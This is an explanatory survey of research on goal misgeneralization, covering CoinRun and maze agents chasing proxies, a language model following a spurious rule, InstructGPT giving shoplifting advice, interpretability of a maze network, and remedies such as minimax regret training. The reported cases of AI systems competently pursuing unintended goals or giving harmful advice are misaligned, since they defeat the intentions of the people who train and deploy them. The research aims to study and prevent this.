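# Whether goals learned by neural networks remain stable across distribution shift

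## What a learned goal is, and what it means for one to stay stable

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns an input, such as the pixels of a game screen or a stretch of text, into an output, such as a move or the next word. The weights start out more or less random, and training adjusts them in small steps until the outputs score well on a measure the developers chose. Trained networks often behave as though they have a goal. A maze-running program, for example, heads for one kind of object and passes others by. Animals, whose brains are biological networks shaped by natural selection and learning, look for food or follow their mothers. What happens to such goals when circumstances change matters in practice to anyone who trains an AI system in one setting and uses it in another. Biologists and psychologists have long studied versions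 of this question in animals and people.

### How training produces a goal

Developers train networks mainly by example or by reward. In training by example, they supply inputs with the right outputs, and each error shifts the weights to make the right output more probable. Language models are first trained this way, with a passage of text as the input and the next word as the right output. In training by reward, or reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a number rather than a right answer, and a training algorithm makes the actions that led to high totals more likely in future. For example, in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in small mazes with a reward of +1 for reaching a particular object and −0.1 for every other step. The most advanced systems are trained first to predict text, then by fine-tuning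 (further training on a narrower set of data or tasks), and then by reinforcement learning on human ratings or on problems with checkable answers.

No one writes a goal into the network at any of these stages. The reward in the maze is a number, and if the rewarded object is a red cross, the same number reinforces heading for red things, heading for crosses, and heading for red crosses alone. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes training as the selection of one function from a large family by its score on the training data. Two functions can score equally well there and behave differently elsewhere. Which of them training finds depends on chance, such as the random starting weights, and on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to learn some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. *The Alignment Problem from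 a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) argues that even a system capable of understanding what its developers meant may not adopt that as its goal, because the training algorithm does the selecting. The algorithm favours low error and perhaps simplicity, regardless of what the developers wanted.

Observers have to infer a system's goal from what it does. A learned goal is what a trained system's behaviour competently brings about across varied situations, as far as tests can show. This is close to Shah and colleagues' definition, which doesn't require the system to represent the goal internally or desire it. The idea goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) adopts a version in which a system has a belief or a desire to the extent that treating it as having one predicts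 its behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps people predict what bears will do as the climate warms, whatever goes on in their heads.

Under stricter definitions, such as that of Ngo and colleagues, a system has internally represented goals only if it consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting outcomes and favouring some over others. Ngo and colleagues consider it an open question how far existing networks do this. The looser definition has the advantage of requiring the same kind of evidence for a program, a rat and a person.

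### Persistence and match

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) rewarded a game-playing agent for getting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and still ran to the right-hand end. The trainers' intended goal was for the agent to get the coin, but its learned goal was to go right. Going right was a proxy for the intended goal, since it led to the coin in training but not reliably after the coin was moved.

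The agent's goal persisted, since the agent kept going right after the coin was moved, but it no longer matched what the trainers intended. People who watch only for change would find nothing wrong with this agent, while people who see it run past the coin may say that its goal has drifted, even though only the coin's position changed. Persistence is good only if the goal was what the trainers intended in the first place. If the developers retrained the agent on levels with scattered coins until it chased coins, the old goal would not persist, but the match would improve.

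Nobody intended a goal for evolved creatures, so we instead use the effect for which selection favoured a drive. The drive matches if it still tends to produce that effect.

### Four ways the situation can change

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which a system was trained or evolved and those it now meets. Four kinds matter for goals:

- A proxy comes apart from the intended goal. The coin moves away from the right-hand end.
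- New or more extreme options appear. Humans evolved to seek the approval of local peers, and social media now offers the approval of millions, an example from Ngo and colleagues.
- The system's own knowledge or abilities grow. An agent that earns reward for chopping trees becomes skilled enough to clear the forest.
- Training continues on something else. Brown and Young trained agents to reach one object and then trained the same agents to reach a different one.

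The tree-chopping agent, from an experiment by Shah and colleagues, shows how the kinds can overlap. Trees in its simulated world grow back faster when more of them are standing, so the best policy is to cut sparingly when few are left. The agent learned continuously, with no separate test phase. While it was still clumsy, getting better at chopping always increased its reward, and nothing in its experience distinguished "chop sustainably" from "chop as fast as possible". Then it became good enough to strip most of its worlds bare, and it received almost no reward for a long time before it learned restraint. When the experimenters set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, it drove the trees permanently extinct. This was a self-generated shift, a change of situation that a system causes itself. The agent's growing ability, rather than any outside change to the environment, made the proxy diverge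 from the intended goal.

These kinds of shift also carry different risks. Moving the coin or adding a new option doesn't change the network's weights, so it mostly puts match at risk. Further training changes the weights, so the goal itself may not persist.

### Failures of competence and failures of goal

A system that does badly in a new setting may have lost its skills, or it may have kept them and be using them to pursue an unintended goal. Shah and colleagues show the difference with an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start. During training, an expert partner visited them in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow. When the experimenters turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near one edge of the map and did nothing coherent, which is a failure of competence. When they instead replaced the expert with a partner that always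 took a wrong order, the agent steered skilfully around obstacles and followed the partner to the wrong spheres. It kept losing reward, even though it could observe its own past reward. The agent had kept its skills and was using them to follow its partner.

The second result is goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than the intended goal. Unlike the more familiar problem of a badly designed reward, it can occur even when the developers rewarded exactly the right thing throughout, as they did here. It can also do more harm than incompetence. An agent that wandered at random among the spheres would usually have ended with a reward of about 0 or 1, whereas the one that followed the wrong partner ended far below zero. Ngo and colleagues add that ordinary improvements may make the problem worse. Suppose a system plans with one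 component that predicts the results of actions and another that scores those results. Better predictions reduce blunders, but if the scoring is off, they also make the system more likely to reach the wrong outcome.

In practice the two failures can be hard to tell apart, because a system that cannot reach a goal may look like one that does not have it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model steer through grid mazes towards a goal square. Its moves got worse as the grids grew larger and the walls denser, but rotating or mirroring a grid, which leaves the difficulty the same, made no significant difference. This pattern suggests limited skill, although the worse moves alone could also have suggested a weaker pull towards the goal. Shah and colleagues guard against this confusion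 by speaking of goal misgeneralization only if the system could also carry out the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little tuning. They call their definition of capability provisional, and it is even harder to apply to animals, which nobody can quickly tune.

### Why behaviour can fit several goals

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the underlying problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Let S be the set of training conditions, and let a policy be a rule for choosing actions. Training is ambiguous between two goals, U and Ũ, if the best policies for U are exactly the best policies for Ũ under every condition in S. The goals substantially diverge if, under some condition, every policy that is best for Ũ does very badly by the standard of U. Friedl and colleagues prove that if training is ambiguous between two substantially divergent goals, and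 the training method might return any agent that performs optimally throughout S, then it may return an agent that pursues Ũ outside S. In one of their examples, a model learns to judge whether computer code is correct from a human engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" earn the same score in training. The two goals give different answers when the model meets code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to spot.

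The theorem proves only a possibility, and its strength depends largely on the assumption that training has no bias between agents that perform equally well. Real training methods do have inductive biases, which may tilt them towards the proxy or towards the intended goal, and the theorem doesn't establish which is more common.

A system's choices depend on its beliefs as well as its goal, so a change in its behaviour does not show that its goal has changed. Bellot and colleagues construct a medical AI that always aims for the best average outcome for its patients. In the training population, treatment A works for 60 per cent of patients and treatment B for 40 per cent. The system then meets patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two internal models of how the disease works fit the training data exactly but make different predictions for these new patients.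 In one, A works for 80 per cent and B for 20 per cent, while in the other A works for 40 per cent and B for 80 per cent. The system will prescribe A or B depending on which model it believes, and we could not have told which from its earlier behaviour.

Smith and colleagues describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triangle in which knowing two corners lets one guess the third. Animals' desires are fairly safe to guess (feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating), so observers can infer a good deal about their beliefs from their actions. With language models, both beliefs and desires are uncertain. A prompt can also change what a model appears to believe, or lead it to play a role, which makes a clean test harder to design.

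### The dispute over what counts as having a goal

If a system's goals are whatever best predicts its behaviour, perhaps they belong as much to the observer as to the system. The dispute centres on a measure from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which builds on Dennett's idea. It scores a candidate goal by how much better that goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing does. Suppose a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right, and goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Someone who assumes that the mouse wants the cheese but sometimes goes the wrong way can predict its choices with an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing. The goal of getting the cheese therefore scores 0.19, and it would score 0.69 if the mouse always went to the cheese.

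Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that such a score measures an objective property of the mouse. The same run through the maze fits a mouse that is after this piece of cheese or any piece, and one that wants to eat the cheese now, save it for later, or just stop being hungry. If a black hole replaced the cheese, the mouse would end up inside it whichever way it turned, so aimless wandering would look the same as perfect pursuit. They don't expect examining the system's internals to settle the question either, since very different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier that saw only the weights did no better than chance at identifying which task a network had learned. They conclude that measures of goal-directedness show how well a system fits the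 observer's model of it.

MacDermott and colleagues already acknowledge part of this. They warn that their score depends heavily on which variables the observer chooses, and that any system without randomness counts as perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions. The experiment on weights is less persuasive because it used very simple networks and examined their raw weights rather than their activity while running. Arghal and colleagues did examine activity, in a language model navigating a maze, and recovered a rough map of where the model and the goal square were. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. However, a map that includes the goal square is not itself a goal, so readings of this kind can supplement behavioural tests but cannot replace them.

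The better reply is that an observer can change the situation. Whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any piece is partly a question about what it will do when someone swaps the piece, and that has an answer. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that true goals may be the ones that keep predicting behaviour across distribution shifts, while spurious ones predict it only in familiar conditions. Langosco and colleagues ran a small test of this sort. Their agent's behaviour fitted both "go right" and "go to the wall at the end of the level", so they made the wall passable, and the agent went through it and kept going. Brown and Young ran a similar test on a larger scale. They put agents in mazes with pairs of objects that training had not prepared them to choose between, and scored each object using some of the agents' choices. For about 90 per cent of the held-out pairs, the scores correctly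 predicted which object an agent would pick more often, which would be surprising if the scores reflected only the observer's interpretation.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if their users state the assumptions. Their criticism still limits how precise a description of a goal can be, because two descriptions that differ only in untested situations are equally good. The choice between them can determine whether the goal counts as persisting. When the coin moved, an observer who had described the agent's goal as "get the coin" would report that the agent lost that goal, while one who had described it as "go right" would report no change. With enough ingenuity, an observer could make any goal seem to persist by redescribing it afterwards. A claim of persistence is therefore weak unless the description has passed some test other than the change it is supposed to explain.

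Judging whether a learned goal is stable therefore requires knowing what the system had learned to bring about, what changed, what it pursued afterwards, and whether that still matched what its trainers intended or what selection had favoured. The agent in the coin game had learned to go right. When the position of the coin changed, the agent kept going right, which no longer matched what its trainers intended.

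## Game-playing agents that went to the wrong place

The agent that ran past the coin comes from the first experiments designed to show a trained agent keeping its skills while pursuing the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train agents on Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games in which a program generates new levels, so that an agent can't do well by memorizing a few of them. The agents saw only the screen pixels, and every game rewarded exactly what the trainers wanted.

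### Four experiments

In CoinRun, the player starts at the left of the level and has to dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. In the test, with the coin in random places, the agent still picked up some coins because they lay in its path as it ran to the right. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, which suggests that it was getting coins by accident.

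Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some training levels. Doing this in just 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced the failure, and higher percentages reduced it further.

In the next experiment, an agent controlled a mouse in a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When the cheese was placed elsewhere, the mouse went to the corner anyway. Other agents were trained with the cheese at varying places in a region around the corner, so the corner was no longer a perfect guide. Larger regions helped, but the agents kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large.

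A second maze experiment removed position as a clue. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, and was then tested in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where the path to the gem went through the red line). The training reward fitted both "reach lines" and "reach yellow things" equally well, so this is a failure only if the trainers meant lines.

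In the last game, keys and chests, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each opening used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so most of the task was finding keys. Test levels reversed that ratio. In them, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen. Unlike corners and right-hand walls, keys were a means to the intended goal, but the agent kept pursuing them when more keys no longer helped.

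### A formal definition

Low reward in the test could also come from an agent that has simply stopped functioning. Langosco and colleagues separate the two cases by asking which of two kinds of explanation better fits the path τ that a system takes. An "agent" has some reward function R and acts so as to score well on it. A "device" follows some fixed rule d for turning situations into actions, with no aim. Each kind of explanation gets a probability, averaged over all the candidates:

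p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and p_agent(τ) is on average greater than p_device(τ). Bayes' rule then weights each candidate goal R in proportion to p(τ | R) · η(R), where η(R) is the weight the observer gives R before seeing the path τ.

They checked the definition in a small grid world where they could compute both sums. One policy reliably walked to where the goal square used to be, and the calculation gave a probability of more than 99.9 per cent that it was an agent. Another had memorized a single route and got stuck when it started from a different square, and the calculation gave it a probability of about 7 per cent. The method doesn't scale well because it is hard to choose sensible weights over all possible goals, and the sums soon become too large to compute. For the Procgen games,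 the researchers therefore relied on watching what the agents did.

The researchers also name two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, because otherwise the agent memorizes sequences of moves and fails in a new setting. There must also be a proxy that matches the intended goal in training but differs from it in the test. Almost any realistic task meets both conditions, but whether goal misgeneralization then occurs depends mostly on inductive bias. The researchers expect agents to favour proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that give more frequent feedback, much as humans care more about food and love than about their number of descendants.

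### Two proxies in one system

These experiments train two components, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come from the current situation. The critic's estimates guide the actor's training, so one might expect the actor to seek the situations that the critic rates highly.

In CoinRun, the agent's critic learned to value the end wall as a proxy for the coin, while its actor learned to move right as a proxy for reaching the wall. Langosco and colleagues collected the critic's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. In a test where the agent could pass through the end wall, the critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, but the actor kept moving right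 and went through it in all 114 cases.

Two parts of one system ranked the same situations differently, which makes it harder to say that a trained system has a single goal. The difference also means correcting the critic might not be enough. Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could misgeneralize even if its critic had learned the true value of every situation.

### Why training did not correct the agents

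A toy calculation shows how little reason training had to prefer "get the coin" to "go right". Suppose that a fraction e of the training levels put the coin somewhere other than the exit, and that in those levels an agent ignoring the coin still hits it with probability b. Suppose also that both kinds of agent survive every level. An agent that seeks the coin earns 10 points per level. An agent that goes right earns 10 in the ordinary levels and 10b on average in the others, or 10(1 − e) + 10eb altogether. Its loss is the difference:

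10 − [10(1 − e) + 10eb] = 10e(1 − b)

When e = 0, the loss is zero whatever the value of b. The two goals then earn identical rewards, so no amount of further training on such levels will favor one over the other.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) ran a crude script in *CoinRun* that only moved or jumped to the right. It got a randomly placed coin in 55.5 per cent of levels, which gives a plausible value for b. With b = 0.555 and e = 0.02, going right loses an average of about 0.09 points out of 10 per level. That is less than 1 per cent of the reward, yet 2 per cent of levels was enough to make a large difference in the real experiment. Evidently a small average loss can redirect training, at least in this game.

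The lemma by Friedl and colleagues described earlier covers the case of e = 0. Its proof constructs an agent that understands the game correctly and is perfectly competent at going right in every possible level. The two goals have the same best policies in every training level, so this agent also performs perfectly at getting the coin throughout training. A training method that may return any agent with perfect training performance may therefore return this one. When the coin is moved elsewhere, the agent still competently goes right instead of getting the coin.

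The lemma proves only that this can happen, and an agent that seeks the coin passes the same training equally well. The lemma also assumes that the two goals are indistinguishable in training, which a single level with a misplaced coin would violate. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) relax that assumption in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and suppose that training stops at any policy within ε of the best average score. If at most a fraction ε of training levels separate the goals, some policy that passes training will pursue the proxy after deployment. This is because the loss in the toy calculation, on this scale, is e(1 − b), which can never exceed e. Like the lemma, this result proves only that an agent can end up pursuing the proxy.

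### Chance and the 89 per cent

The most closely studied example of how often a given proxy wins is the choice of colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the software for the original mazes shrank each picture before passing it to the agent, which made the lines invisible about half the time and the gems about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects to remove this difference. They also simplified the mazes, which cut a training run from 40 hours of processor time to 40 minutes and allowed them to train more than 1,000 agents.

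In the first 100 runs, which differed only in the random seed that set the starting weights and the training levels, most agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Several had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem.

The proposed explanation is that screens encode yellow as red plus green, and the network receives the red, green and blue parts of the picture as separate grids of numbers. An agent can learn to find a yellow line through the red grid or the green one, and training rewards both equally. Agents that rely on the red grid would miss a green line and go for the yellow gem. In mazes with black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a green and a red line accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

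The original agent's behaviour was real, but saying that it "prefers colour to shape" may overstate what it had learned. The results also show how much chance affects what an agent learns. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A developer who tested one agent and then retrained it with a different random seed could not assume that the findings still held. Brown and Young address the wider problem of predicting agents' goals from their training, including when agents are trained on one goal and then another.

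### Longer episodes, language models and photographs

Shah and colleagues looked for the same failure in other settings. In one experiment, the only change after training was that episodes lasted longer. The agent collected apples for reward in a grid world where monsters chased it, and it could pick up shields that destroyed monsters on contact. Agents trained on episodes of 25 steps almost always had monsters around them, so collecting shields was nearly always sensible. In episodes of 200 steps, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, even though shields had never earned them any reward. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps had experienced a world without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on episodes of 200.

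Another experiment used no reinforcement learning and changed no weights. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3 by first asking the user for the unknown values. Every example had exactly two unknowns. They also instructed Gopher to give the expression's value once all the variables were known. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but for 6 + 2 it asked "What's 6?" and gave the answer only after the user had replied. The examples fitted both "ask for what you need" and "always ask something first", and the model followed the second rule.

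Shah and colleagues' evidence from a model in public use is weaker. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting when asked. Perhaps its training contained mostly innocent questions, so the goals "be informative" and "be informative unless it does harm" led to similar ratings. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they may have rewarded such answers, in which case the fault lay in the feedback. Shah and colleagues leave open which explanation is correct.

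They also include image classifiers, such as one that was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. The idea of a goal is less useful here. Langosco and colleagues warn that it is hard to tell lost skills from wrong goals in systems that only label inputs. We can also describe the problem fully without mentioning a goal, by saying that the classifier relied on rulers.

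Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce the failure, and they say these examples provide little evidence of how common it is. The agent that followed its partner to the wrong spheres is better evidence on that question because it came from a project with a different purpose.

### Inside the maze network

The experiments so far looked only at the networks' behavior. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internal workings of one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained on mazes. During training, the cheese was somewhere in the 5-by-5 area at the upper right.

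Mini and colleagues began with the network's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverged. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. A statistical model using only three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork, predicted the outcome with 82.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese". The network was more likely to pursue cheese that was close in a straight line, even after accounting for the number of steps needed to walk there. Mini and colleagues conclude that it had at least two goals and that the situation influenced which of them it followed.

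They then looked for the cheese goal in the network's activity. About halfway through, the network holds 128 grids of numbers, called channels, each laid out roughly like a map of the maze. In eleven of them, the high values followed the cheese. To test whether the network used these channels, the researchers replaced their contents with values recorded in a different maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence behaviour mainly, but not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

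The researchers could also steer the network by hand. Raising just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage, in a single channel, often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze as if the cheese were there. Editing all eleven channels worked slightly better, and moving the actual cheese worked better still, which suggests that the network had other cheese-tracking machinery they hadn't found. Several channels thus carried the cheese goal, and an edit could redirect it. But the mouse was still drawn to the upper right corner, and places far from the path there were hard to target by any of these methods.

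In CoinRun, by contrast, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found signs that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all (*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*). This fits the earlier finding that the critic's estimates were the same with and without a coin. A likely reason is that the cheese moved a little in training, so tracking it helped the agent earn reward, whereas the coin never moved. Two agents that run past their target can therefore differ in how much of the intended goal they have learned, and the one that already tracks its target may be easier to correct.

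### Remedies

The simplest remedy is more varied training, which need not cover everything the agent will meet. In Shah and colleagues' version of CoinRun, agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found coins anywhere in the level. The amount of variation needed depends on the task. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three grid worlds modelled on the earlier games and changed the percentage of training levels that distinguished the proxy from the intended goal. With ordinary training, agents needed about 10 per cent in two of the worlds, one with cheese in a corner and the other with keys and chests, but only about 1 per cent in the third, where the cheese normally lay on a dish.

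Their proposed remedy is minimax regret training, in which an adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is greatest. Regret is the best achievable score in a level minus the agent's own score. Ordinary training maximizes the average score over a fixed mix of levels, so failing in a few rare ones barely lowers that average. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret exactly when the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary keeps choosing such levels until the mouse learns to go to the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the ideal solution to this contest scores within ε of the best possible under any mix of the available levels.

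Real training only approximates the ideal. The researchers tried one method that stores high-regret levels and replays them, and another that also makes random edits to the stored levels. In the world with cheese in the corner, all versions of both methods succeeded at a share of 1 per cent, where ordinary training failed. When the editing method was given the exact best score for each level, it succeeded in all three worlds at every non-zero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. When it had to estimate the best score from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in the world with keys and chests. High scores were hard to reach by chance in the levels that mattered, so the method underestimated how badly the agent was doing there.

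Even with better estimates, the guarantee would still cover only levels that the training system can produce, and it would still assume that the reward is correct in them. If no available level distinguishes the goals, the adversary cannot expose the wrong one. Shah and colleagues give the example of an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a user's meetings with friends. Throughout its training, booking a restaurant would have matched what the user preferred, and few developers would have thought to include a pandemic.

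Other remedies address the new situation when it arises. Trinh and colleagues let a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help, which consistently improved its performance. But methods that used the agent's internal state to decide when to ask requested help only after the agent had made mistakes. If an agent doesn't represent the coin, its internal state won't show that the coin is in an unfamiliar place.

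Armstrong and colleagues mainly tested a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI. They let an agent explore 50 of the changed levels without reward. The algorithm then produced two candidate goals that fitted the original training, in effect "reach the right-hand end" and "get the coin", and a person could choose between them by looking at two pictures. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.7 per cent of levels, compared with 59.1 per cent for a standard agent and 55.5 per cent for the script that always went right. The gain is substantial, but it required access to the changed levels before the final test, and outsiders cannot examine the algorithm.

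Developers could also read the policy before using it. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a chain of simple tests on what the agent observes. The agent learned to cross a grid where the lava was in a fixed place and the goal was always in the top right corner. The tree showed that the agent could solve that layout but had not learned to look for the goal. Nobody can yet read a network with millions of weights in this way, and even the eleven channels in the maze network accounted for only part of its behavior.

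## Maze agents trained on one goal and then another

The agents in the coin and cheese games were each trained in a single stage with one intended goal. Developers train language models in several stages with different aims, and earlier stages can leave effects that ordinary tests miss. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), for example, models that behaved alike after fine-tuning still diverged under identical further training. Brown and Young studied a much simpler case by training maze agents in two stages, which they could repeat hundreds of times.

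### The agents and their tests

Each maze was an 8-by-8 grid in which every square had a 20 per cent chance of being a wall. The agent saw the maze as a small colour picture. Its training goal was an object in one of three colours (black, red or blue) and one of four shapes (cross, plus, diamond or ring). Some agents trained in a single stage. Others then trained on a second object, starting from the weights learned in the first stage. The main analysis covers 108 agents. The full set of 298 includes agents whose training mazes also contained a distractor, an object other than the goal.

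For the tests, Brown and Young added one colour (green) and two shapes (the circle and the hollow diamond) that no agent had trained on. The four colours and six shapes made 24 objects, and every agent faced all 276 possible pairs. With each pair, the agent could go to either object or run out of time before reaching one.

Brown and Young summarized each agent's choices with Elo scores, which chess organizations use to rate players. If objects A and B have scores V_A and V_B, the agent picks A over B with probability

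1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of ten to one. Reaching neither object also has a fixed score of zero, so an agent would usually leave an object with a negative score alone. Most objects had negative scores, although agents trained on more colours and shapes pursued more objects.

These scores, when fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs, predicted the rest with 89.73 per cent accuracy, leaving out near-ties. Since each object has only one score, that accuracy would be hard to achieve if the agents often preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Their preferences were coherent, even though most of the pairs were unlike anything in their training.

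### What survived the second stage

Some features shaped the agents' preferences more than others. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, whereas an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects to diamonds, even though colour and shape predicted the reward equally well in both cases. Across the single-stage agents, shape tended to matter more than colour, and the cross mattered most. Black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, mattered least, and agents trained on black objects relied on shape instead.

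The agents kept preferences from the first stage of training after the second. After training on a blue diamond and then a red cross, one agent still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, and it had come to value crosses as well. To check whether this was general, Brown and Young compared agents whose training differed only in one feature of the first goal, such as its colour. A feature that appeared only in the first stage ended up with a much higher score than it had in agents that never trained on it.

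When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught the agent less about the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more than before, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. The order of the stages therefore mattered when the goals shared a feature, but Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals had no feature in common.

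A likely reason is that an agent that already heads for red things will reach a red cross without learning anything about crosses. The training records fit this explanation. Reward often dropped when the training goal changed and then recovered quickly, but in some runs it didn't drop at all, because the new object had a feature the agent already pursued.

Brown and Young note that their findings are also consistent with loss of plasticity, the tendency of networks to become worse at learning new things as training goes on, but that can't be the whole explanation. The comparison agents also trained in two stages, but without a shared feature, and they learned the new feature better. A general loss of plasticity should have held back both groups.

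### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young also wanted to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten hidden, or latent, numbers and simulates how training would change them. It works as follows:

1. Describe each object by a list φ of ten ones and zeros, one for each colour and shape. A red cross has a one for red, a one for cross and zeros elsewhere.
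2. Give the object a value v = φ · Sw. Here w is the list of latent numbers, and S is a table called the saliency matrix. It sets how fast each feature gains value in training and how much training on one feature affects the others.
3. Turn the value into the probability that the agent goes for the object when it is the only one in the maze, σ(v) = e^v / (1 + e^v).
4. Simulate a stage of training by changing w in 100 small steps, each in the direction that most quickly increases J = σ(v) + τh(σ(v)). The first term is the chance of reaching the goal. In the second, h is entropy, which is highest when the agent is equally likely to go or not, and τ sets how much this counts.
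5. Begin the next stage with the w that the previous stage produced.

An outer loop adjusts S, τ and a common starting value for the latent numbers until the predicted choices fit the observed ones. S, τ and the starting value comprise 57 adjustable numbers, which all 298 agents share.

Without the entropy term, the value of the goal would keep rising for as long as training lasted. With it, the direction of each step is

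(1 − τv) σ(v) (1 − σ(v)) Sᵀφ

The two middle factors are never zero, so learning stops only when v reaches 1/τ. Every step also points along Sᵀφ. If there is no distractor and training runs until it settles, the result of a whole stage is therefore

w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − φ · Sw_old) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

The numerator is the gap between the target value 1/τ and the value the object already has. Geometrically, the formula is a projection that moves w to the nearest point where the new goal has the target value. The fitted τ was 0.698, which gives a target value of about 1.43 and a probability of about 81 per cent that a fully trained agent goes for its goal.

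### A worked illustration

Suppose, for simplicity, that S is the identity matrix, so the agent learns all features equally fast and independently of each other. The latent numbers start at zero and the target value is 2. These values are made up for illustration. The agent trains first on a red cross and then on a black cross.

| | Red | Black | Cross | Value of red cross | Value of black cross |
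|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on the red cross | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| After training on the black cross | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

In the first stage the shortfall is 2, so red and cross each gain 1. At the start of the second stage, the black cross already has a value of 1 because it is a cross. The shortfall is only 1, so black and cross each gain 0.5. If the agent had trained only on the black cross, black would have reached 1 instead of 0.5.

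The agent now values the old red cross at 2.5 and the newly trained black cross at 2.0. Given both, it would choose the red cross in about 62 per cent of the cases where it chose either. Its trainers would not have noticed this during the second stage, because the agent reached the black cross as reliably as the target allowed. Because the first goal persisted, the agent's preferences did not match those of trainers who now wanted it to pursue the black cross.

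The old goal survives in this example because no red object appears in the second stage, so the value of red never changes. The method predicts that the value of red would fall if the old red cross were present as a distractor in that stage, because each step would also move w away from the distractor's features, in proportion to how often the agent chooses it. This kind of persistence therefore depends partly on what the later training leaves out. It doesn't show that an agent would keep a goal that further training penalized.

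### A parallel in animal learning

Psychologists know the same pattern as blocking. As *PALMS* (2026) describes it, an animal learns less about a new cue if other cues that are present already predict the outcome. The standard account is the Rescorla–Wagner model, which *The geometry of learning* (2016) gives as

ΔV_A = α_A β (λ − ΣV)

The change in the strength of cue A depends on the gap between λ, the maximum strength the outcome can support, and the combined strength of all the cues present. The rates α_A and β set how fast the strength changes. This gap plays the same role as the shortfall in the projection formula, a resemblance Brown and Young also point out.

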